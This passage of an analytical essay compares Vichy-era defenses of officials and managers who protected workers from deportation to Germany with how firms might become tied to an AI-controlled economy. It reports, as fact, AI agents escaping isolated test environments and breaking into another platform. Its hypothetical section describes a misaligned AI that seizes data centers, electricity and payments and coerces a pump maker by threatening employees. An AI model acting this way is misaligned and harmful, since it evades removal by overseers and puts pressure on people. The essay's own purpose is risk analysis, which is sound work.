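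France tried its wartime ministers and most senior officials before a High Court of Justice, which held 106 trials of 108 people between 1944 and 1949, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Robert Weinmann, an associate of Bichelonne's who had become the first commissioner general of the STO in March 1943, was brought before the court. His office drafted men for work in Germany. It also controlled transfers between jobs in France, which allowed the authorities to favor firms producing for the Germans. Weinmann could therefore have claimed that his control over transfers kept some men from being sent to Germany.

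In the passage of his defense that de Taillac quotes, he explained why he had put new directors over the officials who had handled labor until then. He said he could not otherwise have changed their methods or carried out his plan. He sounds more like someone trying to make the draft work than someone trying to obstruct it, although he did not say there what the plan was for.

The investigators seem to have concentrated on the workers who had gone to Germany. EHRI's *sous-dossier n° 4 rapport d'ensemble de la Police judiciaire* lists a 53-page police report and a table of French workers deported between June 1942 and July 1944. Listing the workers Weinmann had saved would have been much harder, since nobody could say who would otherwise have been taken. EHRI's *sous-dossier n° 14 interrogatoires récapitulatifs* lists interrogations up to December 1947 and includes a personal note that Weinmann,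 an STO commissioner, sent on 15 October 1943 to a Dr. Michel, presumably Elmar Michel, the head of the German administrative staff. The agreement was less than a month old, and both men had good reason to discuss it. The inventory doesn't give the contents of the note or a verdict.

Hubert Lagardelle, the labor minister, said in his defense that he had never punished officials who failed to deliver workers or ordered an inquiry into any inspector. Two of his staff confirmed this. Chaillé, who had been in the Resistance, testified that Lagardelle was not pro-German and had never told his officials to make an effort for the Relève. The court still gave him a life sentence in 1946, but it was judging his whole record, so the sentence does not show that the judges disbelieved him.

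De Taillac is skeptical of Lagardelle for a different reason. He thinks the minister was too afraid of the Germans and too weak politically to protect the inspectors. After a dismissed employee denounced Jules Lallemand, the head of the inspectorate in Rennes, the Germans arrested him in May 1943, and the ministry could do nothing. Lallemand died in June 1945, soon after the Allies freed him.

Officials who stayed in office often said they had prevented something worse. Leaving was at least possible, since Jean Terray, the ministry's most senior civil servant, resigned in October 1942 because he opposed the September labor law. But Chaillé could help people only because he had stayed. He got one inspector, Jean Cassou, transferred from Mont-de-Marsan to Pau without telling the Germans or the prefect. It seems fair to ask an official who claims to have prevented something worse for examples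 like this.

Having kept people out of Germany could be a weak defense after the war, as a case from Marseille shows. A labor inspector there had asked for money to prevent departures, in two envelopes containing equal sums, one for himself and one for the head of the German office. He had also threatened to send a woman's husband to Germany unless she gave in to him. Although he had protected members of the Resistance, the authorities dismissed him without a pension, and in 1953 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected his appeal.

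The labor ministry's purge commission also considered opinions. An inspector in Lyon received a reprimand for saying in 1940 that Germany's victory was just and that the French should learn from it.

### Employers

Unlike Speer, employers in France were accused mainly of helping the enemy, so a manager who said he had protected his workers by filling German orders was also admitting that he had filled them.

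This may be why Peugeot's managers wrote so much after the war about how they had delayed German orders. They could say they had kept their men in France and given Germany very little in return, while a firm that had delivered on time could say only that it had kept its men in France.

Louis Renault, the best-known employer under suspicion, died in October 1944 before a court could try him. The government nationalized his company as punishment the following January, without a judge having considered any defense he might have made about keeping his workers in France.

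### Benefit, motive and cost

Flächsner treated three claims about the protected factories as one: that workers had benefited, that Speer had wanted them to, and that the benefit made up for what Germany had gained. Each claim needs different evidence, and the case is strongest for the first and weakest for the third.

The scheme probably kept tens of thousands of people out of Germany, and most of them would have preferred a French workshop to a camp beside a German factory that Allied bombers were attacking. Some workers were clearly better off than if they had been deported, but they were still worse off than if they had been free to choose a job.

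There is much less evidence that Speer acted for the workers' sake. He told the court that he opposed raids and arrests because they disrupted production in the occupied countries. He said it was not his concern whether the laws that forced people to work in Germany were justified. Under cross-examination, he discussed the transfer of 50,000 workers from the Atlantic Wall to the Ruhr to repair two bombed dams. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's transcript, he said that the transfer began without his knowledge and had catastrophic results for the work on the Wall.

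Flächsner's best evidence was his claim that Speer kept the protection in place in the summer of 1944, when factories in the West were losing their work and other German offices wanted to take the unemployed to Germany. Sparing men who were producing nothing looks less self-interested, but Speer may have hoped that the factories would start again, or may simply have refused to give in to Sauckel.

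Flächsner was right that Speer's selfish reasons for keeping a worker at home did not make that worker any worse off. Motive matters more in deciding how much credit Speer deserves and in guessing what he would have done if protection had stopped being useful to Germany.

The judges at Nuremberg never had to decide whether the benefit of keeping workers at home outweighed the help to Germany's war. They were trying Speer for his treatment of workers, and running Germany's arms production had not been enough to convict him of crimes against peace. Speer's lawyer, Flächsner, presented the help as a point in his favor, arguing that Speer had met Germany's needs without deporting people. He also stressed that the French factories had mainly made civilian goods. But moving that work to France was meant to free Germans to make arms, and Speer himself told the court that "production for war" meant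 everything that industry made, including civilian goods.

For a French defendant, the same help would have been the main charge. A court would have had to weigh the people who stayed in France against the goods that went to Germany and any time those goods added to the war, and nobody had good figures for either side. The defense was therefore most convincing from someone who could name the people he had protected and show that Germany had gained little in return. Bichelonne could hardly have done that, because he had promised Speer a national production program.

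## Could protecting employees tie firms to an economy controlled by AI?

French managers could protect their employees from being deported to Germany by producing goods for the Germans, which gave some managers a reason to keep producing even when they no longer expected Germany to win. The same motive might matter in an AI-controlled economy, where AI systems decide what to order, who gets materials and whom to pay. No such economy exists, so the comparison can only show what would have to be true for a manager to face a similar choice.

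### What a conditional exemption needs

A conditional exemption like the one Germany offered French firms needs five things:

1. A harm that falls on employees.
2. A power that can lift the harm.
3. Relief that depends on what the firm supplies.
4. A promise that the firm believes.
5. A firm that wants to keep its staff.

An AI system that controlled payments or electricity could meet the first condition fairly easily, by stopping wages or cutting off a district. But Sauckel's levy was also useful to Germany in itself, because the men he took worked for Germany. An AI system with no use for human workers would gain from harming them only if the harm made firms comply. It would therefore need threats that took few resources to carry out, such as blocking a bank account.

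Whether AI could lift the harm depends on how many systems are in charge. One company's purchasing system could not release wages that another company's payment system had blocked, just as the German officials who ordered Belgian steel could not protect the steelworkers from deportation. A single AI system that controlled both purchasing and payments could make a better offer than Speer, who had to fight Sauckel over every promise. Several systems with different aims might obstruct one another, as the Berlin offices did.

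An AI system could probably improve on the 1943 agreement most by tying relief to output. A French plant was either protected or not, and its managers could keep that status while delivering very little. A system connected to a plant's machines could count finished parts by the hour and adjust the relief every week. Managers could still falsify the readings or blame a late supplier, but they would find it harder to slow production.

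It is harder to see why a firm would believe the promise. The firm could watch how the system had treated other suppliers, as French workers could watch whether recruiters entered the protected plants. But it would also have to guess what the system would do once it no longer needed the supplies, and no court could enforce the promise. Paying wages a month in advance would help a little, but safety can't be provided in advance.

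The last condition, that the firm values its staff, becomes harder to meet as firms automate. In the earlier example, where a levy would take one worker in ten, protection was worth 100,000 francs to a firm with 200 workers. It would be worth only 5,000 to a firm with ten. An AI system might then have more power over the owner through his machines or computing supply than through his employees. So the French mechanism best fits a transitional period in which AI systems control orders and payments but people still run the factories and work in them.

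### If an AI system made firms an offer

Suppose a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, has taken over several large data centers and the software that runs a region's electricity and bank payments. The authorities know about it but have failed to remove it. Its data centers need a steady supply of cooling pumps, which it can't yet make.

The system writes to a pump maker with 300 employees. If the firm ships 40 pumps a week, its employees will keep their electricity at home and receive their wages, and the firm may use the system's computing power for design work. If the firm ships nothing, it loses all of this. The manager does not want to help, but accepting would make his staff safer, and he can tell them that pumps are not weapons.

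The offer of electricity most resembles the 1943 exemption, because the system is offering to hold back a harm that it controls. The offer of wages is similar only because the system can block them. If the firm's other customers could still pay it, the money would be an ordinary payment for its work. The computing power is more like the raw materials that the French rationing office steered to firms with German orders, because it helps the firm fill the order and makes it harder for the firm to return to other customers.

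Unlike Sauckel in France, the AI system has no quota to fill, so a second pump maker isn't necessarily worse off when the first accepts. But if electricity ran short, the system could supply its partners first. It could also use the first firm's pumps to run more data centers and extend its control to the second firm's town, in which case the first firm would have protected its own staff by helping to endanger the second firm's.

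An AI system would also need fewer intermediaries than the Germans, who relied on French ministries. If it could run many copies of itself, it could negotiate with every pump maker in the region at once and set different terms for each.

There is good reason to doubt that this would happen, because a misaligned AI system could buy the pumps through a company it controlled, paying the market price without the pump maker learning who the customer was. Threatening the employees would reveal who was behind the order and give the authorities a reason to act. Conditional exemption therefore makes most sense for an AI system that people have discovered but can't remove, which would be in roughly the position of an occupying army.

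In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from test environments that were supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. So AI agents can act outside the limits their developers set. But breaking into a company's computers is very different from controlling a region's electricity and bargaining with firms over it.

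### If nobody made a threat

Firms could also come to depend on an AI-controlled economy without anyone threatening their staff. Suppose large manufacturers hand their purchasing to AI systems, and these systems favor suppliers that let the AI set their production schedules. A maker of metal fittings with 200 employees would rather plan its own work, but if it refuses, it loses every customer that buys through these systems.

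This example assumes that the firm needs staff in proportion to its orders. When AI systems place 10 percent of the orders in its trade, refusing leaves work for 180 of its 200 employees, and the owner may well think his independence is worth that. When they place 80 percent, he would have to dismiss 160 people to keep control of his schedule. Each supplier that gives in also makes automated purchasing more useful to the buyers who have not yet adopted it.

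Like a French manager in 1943, the owner might say he accepted to keep his workers. But nobody is withholding their wages to make him supply fittings. The purchasing systems choose suppliers that are cheap and on time, and they would pass over a firm with no employees just as readily. He can't negotiate an exemption either, because no minister could grant one.

| Condition | France, 1943 | The pump maker | The fittings maker |
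|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to employees | Deportation | Loss of electricity and wages | Loss of jobs |
| Who can lift it | Speer, with Hitler's backing | The AI system | No single party |
| What relief depends on | German orders | Weekly deliveries | Competing successfully |
| Promise | Speer's word | The AI system's word | None |
| Reason to value staff | Skill or concern | Skill or concern | Skill or concern |

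Only the pump maker's case closely resembles 1943. The fittings maker is more like the French arms firms of 1940, which turned to Germany because they had lost their main customer. At that point, no one had threatened to take their workers.

The pump maker's employees would be safe if the authorities removed the AI system that threatens them. No AI system threatens the fittings maker in this way, and taking one purchasing system out of service would probably just move its orders to another.

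### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a much broader version of the argument behind the fittings maker's case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think that people could lose influence over culture and the state as well as the economy, without any AI system planning it. A peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

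The argument starts with why large institutions serve people at all. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people to function. Firms need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes and carry out orders. This gives ordinary people some power even where nobody intended it. Workers can stop a factory by striking, for example.

AI could gradually remove that need. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply faces pressure from competitors that don't. As more firms automate, strikes and boycotts lose their force. A government might then support people who had lost their wages, but it too would have less practical need of them. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another, because economic power influences politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence could eventually become irreversible.

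Kulveit and colleagues don't draw the comparison with French factories, and they describe the opposite situation in one respect. Bichelonne could bargain because Germany needed French labor, whereas they are concerned with what happens to people when nobody needs their labor. Still, the first situation could lead to the second. Firms might tie themselves to AI-directed orders to save jobs while those jobs still mattered, and later lose both the jobs and the power to refuse the orders.

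In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a 2025 reply on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that humans had ever been in control in the way the argument suggests. He expected that there would be many AI systems with many owners, and that they would check one another. He saw no real case that enough of them would collude against people.

This is a strong objection to the pump maker's case. If other AI systems could supply electricity and payments in the region, the threat would fail unless they all joined in. The objection is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which does not require collusion. Thousands of competing purchasing systems could all pass over the fittings maker because each found a cheaper supplier.

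Cowen's point about ownership applies more directly to the gradual case. If the fittings maker's employees also owned shares in the companies that were automating, they would depend less on their wages. That would help only people who owned enough before they lost their jobs, and only while the law still protected what they owned.

Zvi Mowshowitz was more favorable. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he praised the paper and said he had been trying to make a version of the point himself, with little success. Kulveit answered some common objections in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). He thinks people often avoid the problem by assuming that some other part of society will deal with it. For example, someone worried about jobs may count on the state to redistribute the profits without asking what would keep the state responsive.

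That is a fair demand, but it doesn't prove that the state would fail. Governments already support people whose labor they do not need, such as pensioners, although pensioners vote and have working relatives who expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that these reasons for support would weaken along with the demand for labor. They may be right, but this step seems less certain than their claim that competition pushes firms to automate.

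### Need, liberation and law

Germany still needed French workers in 1944, but a misaligned AI system might need people only until machines could do their work. Its promise to the pump maker would lose its value at that point, and the firm could not predict when that would be. If the firm made robots instead of pumps, each delivery would bring that point closer.

By 1943, French managers also had good reason to expect liberation. This gave them a motive to delay, as Peugeot's managers did, and to worry about how a court might later judge them. Managers would have little reason to hold back production if they thought an AI-controlled economy was permanent. They would be in something like the position of a French manager in 1941 who expected Germany to win, had Germany gone on to win.

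But expecting no liberation could also make people resist sooner. A French official could tell himself that he was protecting people until the Allies arrived. With no end in sight, a government or an industry association would have less excuse to wait, and might refuse the first order because it doubted it could refuse later ones. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

AI providers today are companies run by people, and courts can hold them to their contracts. A firm that loses access to an AI model can sue, complain to a regulator or ask another company for help. For now, this is a large difference from the position of a French manager, who had no court in which to enforce Speer's promise when Sauckel's men arrived. These protections would help much less against the misaligned system that threatened the pump maker, because that system would not obey a judgment.

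### How dependent firms are now

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have recently used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* collects the results. In the survey for the first half of November 2025, 17.3 percent of employers said yes. The figure was 24.6 percent by early October 2026 and 25.0 percent in the two weeks to 1 November.

The last figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the Bureau had changed its question. A presidential order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first results with the new wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). The share answering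 yes slipped to 24.2 percent. The new name may have confused people, but no one has shown that it caused the change.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October and found that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23 percent of those with one to four, so the share of workers at AI-using firms is higher than the share of firms that use AI. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI and 32 percent of workers were employed by such firms, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper.

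These figures don't measure how many firms would be in trouble without AI, because a company that used a chatbot for one advertisement counts the same as one that runs its whole business on AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, so most of them could presumably carry on without it. It would be more useful to ask whether a firm could still pay its staff next month if its main AI supplier cut it off today.

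A US Chamber of Commerce survey, reported in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), comes a little closer to that question. Among small businesses using AI, 78 percent thought that limiting their access to it would slow their growth, and 75 percent thought it would hurt their profits. But slower growth is a much smaller problem than being unable to pay anyone. The Chamber is also a business lobby, and it counted 66 percent of small businesses as AI users, far more than the Census found.

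### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 partly tested one firm's dependence. Cursor is a programming tool that uses AI models from several companies. In mid-August, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company for 60 billion dollars. On 28 August, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI justified its decision by saying that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Its agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI offered the longest notice in the contract, 76 days, but said it would not provide any new models in the meantime.

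Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". But he said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could still use those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Engadget reported that Anthropic, a competing supplier, promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor.

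OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI would keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and give more developers access to its advanced Astra models. The agreement also strengthened the rules on how SpaceX could use the models and their output.

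OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports a guess by the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular product while trying to raise revenue before a stock market listing. If so, the supplier needed the customer as well. That would fit the outcome, but neither company has confirmed it.

The episode does not look much like the situation in 1943. OpenAI had not threatened Cursor's employees, and it was asking for better assurances about its own product, not for goods. People made the decision, under a contract that set how much notice they had to give. Cursor also had an unusually rich owner with its own AI models.

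It does show how quickly a firm's access to AI can come into question for reasons unrelated to how well it serves its customers. In earlier cases, Anthropic restricted access to its models for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, and two months later it cut off OpenAI itself, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. A small company that had built its only product on one of these models would have had much more to fear than Cursor did, and so would its employees.

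### What would weaken the tie

Alternative suppliers helped Cursor only with the particular problem it had. Getting an OpenAI model through Microsoft or Amazon helps if OpenAI cancels a contract, but not if the model itself fails or becomes unsafe. To guard against that, a firm needs another company's model, preferably in a different data center. It also needs to test the switch beforehand, since an untested backup may take months to get working.

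The fittings maker needs other customers more than it needs other AI suppliers. Public bodies could be among those customers, buying part of what they need from firms that set their own production schedules. This would probably cost more, and taxpayers might reasonably ask what they were getting for the extra money. But if a fifth of the trade's orders were always open to independent firms, a firm that refused AI-directed orders would still have some business to compete for.

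Public income support would reduce what employees lose when their employer turns down an order. If a worker earns 3,000 dollars a month and would receive 2,000 in support, losing her job costs her 1,000 dollars a month instead of 3,000. Her employer might then feel freer to turn down the order, because she would suffer less hardship. The support would have to last well beyond an ordinary spell of unemployment, since the orders might never come back.

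Kulveit and colleagues object that this shifts the burden to the state. The objection is serious if most tax revenue comes from AI-run companies, because the government would then depend on the economy it was helping people to refuse. Income support would also do little for the pump maker's employees unless the state could pay them in a way the AI system could not block, such as cash, and even then it would not keep their electricity on.

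Firms could also refuse together. Suppose the AI system needs 400 pumps a week and ten firms can each make 50. If one firm refuses, the other nine can still make 450, so the refusal endangers that firm's staff without causing a shortage. If three refuse, the system is 50 pumps short. Each firm therefore has a good reason to refuse only if it expects at least two others to do the same, and each would be tempted to let the others take the risk. A shared fund for the employees of firms that refused would make joint refusal easier, as strike funds make it easier for workers to strike.

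Joint refusal has practical problems. Competition law might treat it as an illegal boycott, at least until a government approved it. The AI system could also offer one of the firms much better terms to abandon the others. And refusal is effective only while the system needs what the firms make, so it would work better early on, before machines could make the pumps. Similarly, the fittings maker and his competitors could achieve more together while AI systems placed 10 percent of the orders than when they placed 80 percent.

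The French experience suggests that giving employees protection outside the firm could also weaken the tie, as farms did for men avoiding the labor draft. For the pump maker's staff, the equivalent might be local generators, stores of food and a means of payment that did not depend on the system's software. These would directly reduce the harm from refusing the order, so the manager could refuse without having to trust his competitors or the system's promise.
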